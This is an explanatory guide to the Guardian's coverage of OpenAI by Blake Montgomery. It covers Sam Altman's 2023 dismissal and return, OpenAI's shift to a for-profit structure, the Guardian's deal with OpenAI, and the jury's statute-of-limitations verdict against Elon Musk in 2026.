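# Blake Montgomery's Guardian coverage of OpenAI, Sam Altman and the fight over who governs the company

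## Who is Blake Montgomery, and what should a reader know before reading the coverage?

Blake Montgomery is the US technology editor of the Guardian, the British newspaper, and hosts TechScape, its weekly technology newsletter. Since November 2023 Montgomery has covered OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, through a long fight over who governs it. The nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. OpenAI then turned its commercial arm into a more conventional company, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, took Altman to court, accusing him of abandoning the original mission. By the summer of 2026 Musk had lost at trial and OpenAI had filed to sell shares to the public.

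Montgomery was new to the Guardian when the story broke. Roush (2023), in *Guardian hires Montgomery to be US tech editor*, reported the appointment on 26 September 2023, less than eight weeks before Altman's dismissal. Montgomery came from the technology news site Gizmodo, where the job involved editing tech news and managing a team of reporters, according to Ahmed (2022) in *Gizmodo hires Montgomery as deputy editor*. Before that, Montgomery worked at The Daily Beast, whose own page lists a job as a breaking news reporter and editor in San Francisco and earlier work covering Silicon Valley. Roush also lists BuzzFeed, where Montgomery reported first on technology and then on breaking news, the education-technology publication EdSurge, and a degree from Stanford. Montgomery's career has been in news reporting, much of it close to the companies in question. Neither hiring notice mentions a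 background in corporate law or machine learning, both of which are important to the OpenAI story.

OpenAI is only part of Montgomery's job. The commercial directory journalist.net has a page titled *Blake Montgomery*, with machine-written summaries of 21 articles from April to August 2026. About eight are mainly about OpenAI or its rivalries with Musk and the AI company Anthropic. The others cover subjects including Meta's child-safety cases, datacenters, memory-chip prices and Donald Trump's crypto income. The directory is useful for finding articles but for little else. It lists Montgomery, the Guardian's US tech editor, under "United Kingdom" and seems to include one newsletter twice under different headlines. It also leaves out co-authors, which matters because Montgomery shares the byline on several OpenAI pieces and other Guardian reporters wrote many more.

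### News report, analysis, newsletter

Montgomery writes about OpenAI in three forms, which leave very different amounts of room for opinion.

A news report sets out what happened and attributes each disputed claim to a person or a document, though the reporter's judgement still shapes it through the choice of whom to quote and what to put at the top. In an analysis, the writer argues for their own reading of events, such as that a verdict removes an obstacle to a share sale, and needs to support it with evidence or outside experts. In TechScape, the loosest of the three formats, Montgomery comments in the first person and can call a lawsuit petty without citing an expert who agrees.

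Two headlines from April 2026 show how far apart these can be. "Elon Musk and Sam Altman face off in court over OpenAI's founding mission" takes no side. "The personal pettiness of the Elon Musk v OpenAI trial" passes judgement on the proceedings weeks before the jury did. Anyone who cites the second as something the Guardian "found" has turned a columnist's opinion into a fact. (Headlines are weak evidence of a writer's views in any case, since at most newspapers somebody else writes them.)

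The coverage begins with the November 2023 news reports on Altman's dismissal. These are the main OpenAI pieces of 2026. The last column is based on each piece's structure. A piece that moves from OpenAI to another subject, such as job cuts at Meta, is almost certainly an edition of the newsletter.

| Month (2026) | Headline | Form |
|---|---|---|
| April | Elon Musk and Sam Altman face off in court over OpenAI's founding mission | News report |
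| April | The personal pettiness of the Elon Musk v OpenAI trial | Newsletter |
| May | How Sam Altman's victory over Elon Musk clears way for OpenAI's trillion-dollar ambitions | Analysis |
| May | What did we learn from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's courtroom drama? | Newsletter |
| May | Musk and Altman's AI rivalry reaches boiling point as IPO race heats up | Newsletter |
| June | Anthropic surges as OpenAI struggles to keep up | Newsletter |
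| June | OpenAI confidentially files for initial public offering on US stock market | News report |
| June | Canadian mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led her daughter to kill herself | News report |

(An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock market.)

Half the pieces on the list are newsletters, which show much of what Montgomery thinks of OpenAI and are best read as argument. The news reports are a better place to start for a reader who wants to know what happened at the company.

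### OpenAI's structure up to 2023

Nearly every dispute in the coverage goes back to an unusual piece of corporate design, and the articles are hard to follow without it.

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Altman and Musk, said they would develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, without pressure to earn a return. Under American law, a charity of this kind has no owners. It may pay salaries and earn income, but it may not hand out profits, and it must use its assets for its stated purpose. These rules explain why Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, told the jury in his opening statement that the defendants "stole a charity", as quoted in Michigan Public's *As trial against OpenAI begins, Elon Musk seeks Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). Musk never owned a share of the nonprofit, so the accusation is about what Altman and the others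 did with money that donors gave for a particular purpose.

In 2018 OpenAI set out its purpose more fully in a charter, which states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put another party's interests ahead of one's own; in an ordinary company, the directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. The charter is about artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to spread the benefits of such systems widely, and to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to building one first. Humanity cannot attend a board meeting or bring a lawsuit, so in practice the duty depended on the directors who interpreted it.

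Training large AI models takes more computing power than donations could buy, and investors do not put billions into an organisation that cannot pay them a return. In 2019 OpenAI therefore added a commercial arm, the capped-profit company, whose investors could earn a return up to a limit. For the first round the limit was 100 times the investment, so a backer who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower limits for later rounds. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and later became the largest backer by far.

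The cap limited how much investors could take out, and a separate rule kept them from taking control. The nonprofit's board governed both the nonprofit and its commercial arm, chose its own members, and could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had billions at stake but no vote, and OpenAI warned them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Most directors had to be people without shares in the company, so they had no financial reason to keep a profitable chief executive.

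On paper this was a strong check, because the board could refuse to release a lucrative product it thought dangerous and no shareholder could overrule it. But the directors controlled very little besides that legal authority. Microsoft owned the computers, and the staff, many of whom held a stake in the commercial arm, could quit. In November 2023 four of the six directors used their authority to dismiss Altman. Helen Toner, one of the four, later explained that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024).

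The structure changed in October 2025, when the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit that controls it took the name OpenAI Foundation. The date of an article by Montgomery therefore matters when it refers to "the board" or "the nonprofit".

### The Guardian's own deal with OpenAI

The Guardian has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, which Montgomery covers. OpenAI (2025) announced a "strategic partnership" with the newspaper's publisher, Guardian Media Group, on 14 February 2025.

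The deal lets OpenAI use Guardian journalism in ChatGPT, which then had 300 million weekly users, and show summaries of it with attribution and links. OpenAI promised users "extended summaries", while the publisher, in a statement reproduced by Press Gazette, described "attributed short summaries and article extracts" and added that the archive was part of the deal. OpenAI's announcement does not mention training its models on Guardian articles.

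The Guardian gets money, credit and software. Press Gazette, a news industry trade publication, reported that the paper would be compensated for the use of its journalism but gave no figure. The group also agreed to roll out ChatGPT Enterprise, the chatbot's version for companies, and use it to build products and tools for readers and staff. Keith Underwood, the group's chief financial and operating officer, presented the agreement as recognition of the "intellectual property rights and value" of its journalism.

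When Press Gazette asked ChatGPT to summarise the day's news from the Guardian, the chatbot produced 260 words with no link to the paper. Asked about a Guardian exclusive on a copyright row over James Bond, it gave a 140-word summary with one small link at the bottom. ChatGPT was already using the Guardian's journalism, and the publisher had to choose between being paid for that, suing over it and putting up with it.

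Publishers have split on that choice. The Associated Press signed with OpenAI in 2023, and Engadget's *The Guardian is the latest news organization to partner with OpenAI* described the deals since then as a flood. The Financial Times, Axel Springer, Hearst and News Corp have signed, while the New York Times, the Intercept and Mumsnet sued OpenAI over its use of their work in training. The Guardian signed with OpenAI and, at about the same time, joined a lawsuit against the Canadian AI company Cohere. The suit, filed on 13 February 2025, accuses Cohere of using publishers' content without permission.

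Critics found the partnership hard to reconcile with what the paper publishes. An early critic, The New Publishing Standard, is a book-trade site dismissive of AI's opponents. It called the paper a "comfort zone for the Luddite Fringe" and contrasted the deal with Guardian headlines about AI "theft" from novelists and artists.

The sharper attack came a year later, from the other direction. The Guardian ran a column by the historian Rutger Bregman headlined "Quit ChatGPT: right now!", which the course site Writing, Rhetoric, and AI dates to 4 March 2026. Bregman asked readers to cancel their subscriptions and delete the app. He argued that US immigration officers were using a screening tool built on ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had helped launch a $125 million lobbying effort against state regulation of AI. The New World's *The Guardian's hypocrisy over OpenAI* (2026) asked whether a business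 partner of OpenAI was the right place to start a boycott of the company. The magazine quoted Carole Cadwalladr, formerly of the Observer, who said she believed in the Guardian's importance as a liberal institution and then wrote that "this rank hypocrisy stinks". The piece includes no response from the Guardian, though the paper may have given one elsewhere.

The charge against the publisher seems fair, or at least hard to answer briefly, because the company takes OpenAI's money while publishing calls for readers to withhold theirs. It is a much weaker reason to distrust Montgomery's reporting. People usually worry that such deals buy gentle treatment, but the paper published about as hostile an article as a customer could write, which is some evidence that this deal did not. The New World raised the usual worry about a different outlet, questioning whether Politico could report impartially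 on limits to teenagers' social media while Instagram sponsored its London newsletter.

However, Bregman's column is weak evidence about the news desk. It was an opinion piece by an outside writer, and a newspaper can let its columnists write freely and still be timid in its reporting. Montgomery's own headlines since the deal are better evidence. A paper anxious to please OpenAI would be unlikely to choose "Anthropic surges as OpenAI struggles to keep up", or to devote a news report to a mother who blames ChatGPT for her daughter's death. But readers cannot tell from headlines whether there were investigations that nobody started. They also cannot judge how much the Guardian would lose if OpenAI ended the deal, because the size of the payment is not public.

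The reports on Altman's dismissal came fifteen months before the partnership, so it cannot have influenced them. A suspicious reader can compare their tone with that of the 2026 pieces, but only roughly, because OpenAI changed so much in between. Coverage of copyright probably calls for the most care, because the Guardian is a paid supplier to one AI company and is suing another. The publisher has much less at stake in the powers of OpenAI's board or the evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

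Disclosure would ease most of this. Vox, an American news site whose parent company also has an agreement with OpenAI, discloses it in its articles about OpenAI. The Guardian had no deal to disclose in 2023. journalist.net's summaries of Montgomery's 2026 articles mention no disclosure, but summaries would normally omit one, so the articles may still carry it. Readers can check the Guardian's own page for each article, since syndicated copies on other sites sometimes lose their notes.

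## What did Montgomery report when the board dismissed Altman, and has it held up?

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving, and Montgomery and Dani Anguiano reported it for the Guardian the same day. They had little information. In a short statement on its website, OpenAI (2023) said the nonprofit board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, was meant to step down as board chair and remain president, but he resigned within hours.

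Montgomery and Anguiano reported this, along with Microsoft's reaction and the surprise among OpenAI's staff. They also admitted that nobody knew what Altman had allegedly hidden.

Montgomery's coverage drew on two news agencies and overlaps heavily with their stories. Dastin, Tong and colleagues, writing for Reuters, reported that many employees learned the news from an internal announcement and the company's blog. O'Brien's (2023) Associated Press story, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, included Brockman's message to staff ("based on today's news, i quit"), an emailed statement from Microsoft and the history of OpenAI as a nonprofit. O'Brien also reported that OpenAI declined to answer questions about the alleged lack of candour. The board's statement and Brockman's message were public anyway.

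So Montgomery and Anguiano didn't need their own sources for any of the main facts. They mostly chose which facts to include, and they said plainly that the central one was missing. Newspapers normally cover the first hours of a story this way, but it means that if the Guardian and the Associated Press agree on a detail, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### "Allegedly lying"

The headline gave the reason for Altman's dismissal as "allegedly lying", which went further than the evidence. The board had written that he was "not consistently candid". Lying means saying something you believe to be untrue, but someone can fail to be candid just by leaving things out or answering a question too narrowly. "Allegedly" doesn't fix this, because it implies an unproven accusation of lying, and on 17 November the board had not publicly made one.

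Other outlets worded their reports of the same statement differently. The Associated Press story, which Michigan Public ran as *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman for lack of candor with company* (2023), stays close to the statement. Robison's report for Fortune, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023), put the board's own phrase in the headline. The Stack, a technology site, wrote that OpenAI had fired Altman for "allegedly misleading the board", which at least leaves room for misleading by omission. Boing Boing (2023) dropped the "allegedly" and said OpenAI had fired Altman "for lying", but conceded in the same post that no credible facts were out.

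The Guardian's wording is reasonably defensible, because boards usually part with a chief executive in bland language, and a public complaint about candour is so unusual that many people took it as a polite way of alleging dishonesty. That inference may well have been right, but the headline presented it as the board's charge. Quoting the three words would have been safer and hardly longer.

### Altman's return

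Several of the facts reported on the first day were out of date almost immediately. Murati was in charge for only two days before the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Montgomery accurately quoted Microsoft's statement that it "remains committed to Mira and their team", but by Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new research team. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) cites a source who said Microsoft had learned of the dismissal only a minute before the public.

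The surprised employees turned out to matter most. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Reinstates Sam Altman To Board Of Directors*, 743 of the 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and the two men came back. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, although he had sat on the board that dismissed Altman and had told him the news himself.

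On 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Altman and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, described the new arrangement in messages to the company. Taylor would chair a board with the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal to keep a seat. The other three, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

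Montgomery did not write all of the Guardian's coverage that week. Milmo (2023), for example, wrote the Guardian Weekly's long piece of 24 November, *Disrupted Figurehead's exit plunges AI sector into chaos*. It quoted the board's phrase about candour directly, so the paper's readers had the original wording within a week. The first-day report, written with Anguiano, is the reliable basis for judging how Montgomery handled the dismissal.

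### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the independent review promised when Altman returned. They hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors, and concluded that the board had stated its reasons accurately in its post of 17 November. They found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

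OpenAI's new board responded by declaring full confidence in Altman and giving him back his seat. But the finding's wording, "did not mandate", leaves open whether the old directors made a sensible choice, because a board is rarely obliged to dismiss a chief executive, even though many things can justify it.

The WilmerHale review also corrected an impression that readers could easily have taken from the early coverage, that the board had completed an investigation before dismissing Altman. The board said its decision followed a "deliberative review process", a phrase Dastin and colleagues quoted and O'Brien shortened to "a review found". WilmerHale's lawyers found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. The lawyers also considered the board's post accurate, and it is hard to tell how those findings fit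 together because OpenAI never released a full report.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revisited the matter in a New Yorker investigation of Altman. Many current and former employees told them they were shocked that OpenAI had disclosed so little. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the review. A person with direct knowledge called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". The blogger thezvi called the review "mostly fake" in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the investigation. That seems too strong, because the published summary supports the old directors on their authority and on the accuracy of their statement, and a pure whitewash would probably have left both points out. But two of Altman's new colleagues supervised the review and OpenAI chose what to publish, so it does little to clear Altman.

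### What colleagues said about Altman's candour

Farrow and Marantz had far more material than anyone had in 2023. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said they interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos. The documents included about seventy pages that Sutskever had compiled in autumn 2023, largely from Slack messages, to persuade fellow directors that Altman should not run the company. He sent them as disappearing messages, apparently because he was afraid of Altman.

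Farrow and Marantz wrote that they found no "smoking gun" in the secret memos. Altman had allegedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream and been deceptive about safety requirements. Any one of these episodes could have been confusion, or a manager trying to keep everybody happy. Sutskever's case depended on there being many such episodes, which makes it hard for outsiders to check and may help explain why the board never gave the public an example.

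Some of this has since come out under oath. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, according to Fortune (2026). He testified that he had been thinking about such concerns for roughly a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had signed the letter for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, so his signature doesn't show that he thought the memo was wrong.

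The Guardian's headline was closer to one director's private opinion than the board's own statement was. It was still a weak headline for that Friday. Montgomery and Anguiano told readers that nobody knew what the accusation was about, so they could not have been relying on Sutskever's memo.

Toner gave a broader account, testifying that the board acted not on a single cause but on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also cited complaints from two members of Altman's inner management team and what she called his manipulation of board processes, in a deposition quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. In her most concrete example, she learned of ChatGPT's release when an employee asked another director whether the board was aware of it. If that's right, the people legally responsible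 for OpenAI heard about its most important product by accident, which would be a failure of candour even if nobody lied.

Farrow and Marantz reported that directors were alarmed to discover another arrangement, in which Altman had promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would step down as chief executive if they both ever asked him to. This in effect gave them a power that belonged to the board. All three men confirmed the pact. Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic", and Altman disputed the suggestion that he had made the promise in exchange for the job.

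Murati had worked under Altman and then briefly replaced him. In recorded testimony she described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust*. She said that he had created chaos among senior staff and had at times deceived her. (Bloomberg Government has Murati blaming the chaos on Musk, which looks like a slip, since he had left OpenAI in 2018.)

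Altman denied the central charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He blamed "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and complained that the directors gave him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). WilmerHale's finding that he never got a chance to respond partly supports that complaint. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman first said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". After Molo pointed out that this wasn't the question, Altman answered, "I do not think so," according to DW.

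Farrow and Marantz reported an earlier conversation that is more awkward for Altman. In their account, directors pressed him on a tense call after the dismissal to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman told Farrow and Marantz he did not recall saying it, and thezvi noted that this is not a denial.

All this testimony deserves some skepticism. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers made Altman's credibility a main line of attack. They also picked the passages that suited them. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI. But Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, when he was still OpenAI's chief scientist and had good reason to want the company to do well, and Toner was an independent director with no equity in it. Because people with different jobs and interests described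 Altman in broadly the same way, it is hard to believe the board invented the problem, though their agreement doesn't prove each incident or show that dismissing him in that way and at that speed was wise.

### Was safety the reason?

Montgomery and Anguiano included OpenAI's history as a nonprofit but did not name a dispute over safety as the cause of the dismissal. Within days, that could have looked like a large omission. On 20 November, the software developer Willison (2023) recommended an Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel as strong support for the theory that a deep split between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who wanted to move cautiously led to the dismissal.

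OpenAI has consistently said that safety concerns did not prompt Altman's dismissal. In a memo to staff just after it, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap ruled out malfeasance and anything to do with safety practices, and blamed a breakdown in communication. WilmerHale's lawyers also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development.

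The later evidence doesn't fully fit either version. The reasons Toner listed at the trial concerned honesty and oversight, which is close to what WilmerHale found. But some of what the directors felt misled about involved safety. Farrow and Marantz reported that McCauley learned from an employee that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board and had not mentioned it. Sutskever had argued that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

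A board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believes what he tells it, including about safety, even if it agrees with him about how fast to build AI. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman did not work at OpenAI and depended on him for much of what they knew. If this is what happened, the Guardian's first report was right to focus on Altman's candour and leave out the theory of a safety revolt, even if it did so mainly because the board had given no other explanation.

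## What did Montgomery report about OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure and Musk's lawsuit?

When Altman returned in November 2023, the nonprofit board still formally controlled OpenAI. Within a year, the company was planning to change that. Montgomery's two main pieces on the subject are a news report of 27 April 2026 and an analysis of 18 May, written at the start and end of Musk's trial. The conversion had happened half a year earlier, so the order of events has to come from court papers and other outlets.

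### The conversion

In 2024, OpenAI drew up a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have kept a valuable stake but lost the power it had used against Altman.

Musk, who was already suing, asked a federal court on 29 November 2024 to block the plan, arguing in part that OpenAI lacked approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise its charity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the request. In February 2025 Musk tried to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.4 billion, and OpenAI turned him down, as Fortune (2026) reported before the trial.

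On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The commercial arm would still change its legal form, and Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the lawsuit would continue.

The final deal closed on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general had approved it. The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the new company and Microsoft received 27%. By late 2026, those stakes had fallen to about 22.5% and 23.3%. A stake that size wouldn't normally give the foundation control, so its power rests on its right to appoint the company's directors.

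OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing of 10 April that the attorneys general spent more than a year on their review and won changes confirming that the nonprofit remained in control. The filing is one side's argument, but it is awkward for Musk that he made no attempt to block the October deal and that his own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings. Most of the trial was therefore about what OpenAI did years before the October conversion.

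### The report of 27 April

Montgomery, Dara Kerr and Nick Robins-Early wrote the first trial report, published the day jury selection began. They reported Musk's accusation that Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. The subheading of The Guardian's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Face Off in Court* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that Musk was "motivated by jealousy".

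The report also covered what Musk wanted from the court. In a filing on 7 April, less than three weeks earlier, he asked the judge to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). Any money awarded would go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

In January Musk had asked for a different remedy. OpenAI told the court that his notice that month named only one, a payment of more than $100 billion from the nonprofit to Musk himself. Toberoff told the Wall Street Journal that Musk "is not seeking a single dollar for himself" and that this had been the essence of the case from the start. OpenAI called the change an ambush and argued that the judge had already ruled Musk had no standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. The January notice makes Toberoff's account of the case's history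 hard to believe, although the new remedy did fit the accusation better than the old one.

Montgomery, Kerr and Robins-Early were right to connect this to OpenAI's planned IPO. The company was preparing to sell shares in the corporation that the conversion had created, and an order undoing the conversion would have left investors unsure what they were buying and who would run it.

They also reported OpenAI's main answer on the history, that Musk had accepted the idea of a for-profit arm in 2017. Evidence at the trial largely supported this. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that by 2017 the founders were arguing about how to raise billions of dollars and whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of any for-profit entity. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control and tried to fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla.

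This undermines Musk's portrayal of himself as a donor who only wanted a charity, but it does less to settle whether OpenAI behaved properly. Someone can accept a for-profit arm in principle and still object to the one that emerged, especially after Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, when the limits on investors' returns were removed. If the money was held for a charitable purpose, one donor's private ambitions wouldn't have freed the directors to spend it on something else.

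### How a case can fail on timing

The jury returned its verdict on 18 May. Montgomery's analysis, published the same day, reported that the jurors had decided unanimously in under two hours and explained that the verdict rested on a three-year deadline for suing. Montgomery was right to stress the deadline. Reuters' *Instant View* (2026) opened by reporting that the jury had found OpenAI "not liable" for allegedly straying from its mission, which is easy to misread as a ruling that it hadn't strayed.

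A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, and a court can decide whether the plaintiff met it before considering whether the defendant did anything wrong. These deadlines exist because memories fade, documents disappear, and people need to be able to make plans without worrying about very old disputes. The time limit generally starts running when the alleged wrong happens, though for some claims it starts only when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about it.

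Musk filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024. He had three years to bring the main claim, breach of charitable trust (using charitable assets for another purpose). If that period began in 2019, when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company, it ended in 2022 and he filed about two years late. If it began with Microsoft's 2023 investment, he had until 2026 and filed in time.

The two sides argued for roughly those dates. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk argued that the breach wasn't complete until the 2023 investment removed the profit caps, or at least that he didn't know of it before then. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019. Before trial, the company had twice asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the case on this ground. She refused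 both times because the parties disagreed about facts, and left the question to the jury.

The deadlines weren't identical for every claim. The American Bazaar gives a different cut-off date for each:

| Claim | Defendants | Harm had to fall on or after | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI Foundation | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit gained unfairly) | The same three and the new company | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
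| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | 14 November 2021 | Not reached |

"Three years" is correct for the central claim, but the cut-off for unjust enrichment was two years before Musk sued. The simplification is small and doesn't change the result.

The verdict form shows why the jurors stopped where they did. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, goes through it question by question. The first question asked whether the deadline barred the charitable-trust claim, and the jurors ticked "yes". That sent them past the questions about who had done what and on to unjust enrichment, where they again ticked "yes" on timing. The form then told them to skip everything else. They never answered whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had breached a trust, or whether Microsoft had helped. They also skipped two of OpenAI's other defences: that Musk's delay had unfairly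 harmed the defendants, and that his own conduct should disqualify him. (Daily Journal has the jury clearing Microsoft on timing too, but Chakraborty and Law360 agree that the jurors never got that far. The judge dismissed that claim herself.)

The jurors could have answered "yes" on timing whether they thought OpenAI betrayed its donors in 2019 or did nothing wrong at any point. Musk wrote afterwards that "the only question is WHEN they did it", but the jury made no finding on whether OpenAI did it.

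Musk sued in August 2024, more than a year before the conversion closed, and the jury found that he should have acted sooner on earlier events. Even a full ruling on those events might not have settled whether the October 2025 deal was proper. The two attorneys general did examine that deal, and their approval is the closest thing to an official answer.

### "Technicality" or "substantive"?

Montgomery quoted people who disagreed about what the result meant. Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, called it a "technicality", while OpenAI's lawyer called it substantive. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, discussed what it meant for investors and what it left unresolved.

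The lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one", according to Daily Journal. He interpreted the verdict as the jury telling Musk that he sued late because he was saving his claims to use against a competitor he couldn't beat in the market.

The jurors had to decide what Musk knew and when, which took more than checking a filing date. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports their conclusion that he had enough information to sue years earlier. They found against him even though he had told them he didn't understand what was happening until much later.

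The second half is advocacy, because nobody asked the jurors why Musk waited, and the questions they skipped included the one about his own conduct. Savitt also said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts", and described OpenAI as a mission-driven nonprofit, but the verdict form contains no finding about OpenAI's character.

Bracy's word is better for the issue she seems to care about, whether a charity's assets ended up where they should. Both sides argued that issue at length, but the trial ended without a ruling on it. Musk's side relied on messages from 2015, in which Musk told Altman he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction" and Altman promised a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. The defence replied that the conditions on Musk's donations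 were too vague to create a charitable trust, and that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. OpenAI also said it had spent his $38 million "exactly as intended", as quoted in Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

Both arguments have some merit. A charity that swaps control of a laboratory for $200 billion in shares still has substantial assets, but money is not the same as the power to stop a dangerous product, and the donors were promised something closer to that power.

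Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) reported that the jury had avoided a potentially landmark ruling, but that legal observers still thought the case raised major questions about founders' promises and corporate accountability. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* draws the more useful lesson that private individuals are poorly placed to enforce the rules on nonprofits. Musk could spend almost without limit, and he still ran into a deadline and a ruling that he couldn't sue on the charity's behalf. OpenAI also argued that California law doesn't let a former donor and former director ask for a director's removal. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general, who had already agreed to the restructuring.

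The outcome was simpler for investors. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called it a "huge win" in comments Reuters collected. The verdict removed the one lawsuit that could have undone the new structure, so Montgomery's headline claim that it "clears way" for the company's ambitions is sound with respect to Musk but slightly overstated otherwise. OpenAI was valued at around $852 billion at the time, according to Law360, so "trillion-dollar" described a hope, and dozens of other lawsuits were pending.

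### Contract, charges and $150 billion

The analysis is less reliable in its use of legal terms. It describes the dispute in terms of a contract, but no contract claim went to the jury. The word probably comes from the original complaint, which, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, alleged contract violations, fraud, conspiracy and false advertising. Musk started with 26 claims. By 10 April four were left against OpenAI, none of them contract claims, and only two of those reached the verdict form.

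In a contract claim, Musk would have needed a binding agreement, and the harm would have been a broken promise to him. A breach of charitable trust instead harms the charity's purpose, and any remedy is meant to benefit the public, which is why the January request for a personal payout looked so strange.

"Charges" is wrong too, since prosecutors bring charges and this was a civil suit between private parties. The American Bazaar made the same mistake. Few readers will have thought Altman was at risk of prison, but next to an accusation of stealing, the word can suggest a criminal case. The April report has a related problem in its subheading, which says the lawsuit "accuses Altman of fraud". The fraud claim was still in the case on 10 April, but the jurors never had to consider it.

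The Guardian's figure for damages was $134 billion in April and $150 billion in May. The first figure clearly comes from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, according to Daily Journal. As OpenAI described the method to the court, Wazzan took the current value of the business, multiplied it by the nonprofit's share, and multiplied that by the portion of the nonprofit's value he credited to Musk. The result depends mostly on the last step, which requires somebody to decide how much of the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars came from $38 million given years earlier.

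The origin of the $150 billion figure is harder to find. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) used the same number, while SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a CNBC figure of up to $180 billion. OpenAI complained that Musk's amended demand in April named no sum. The $134 billion figure is safer to quote if it is presented as one expert's estimate. Nothing in the record suggests that Musk increased his demand between the two articles.

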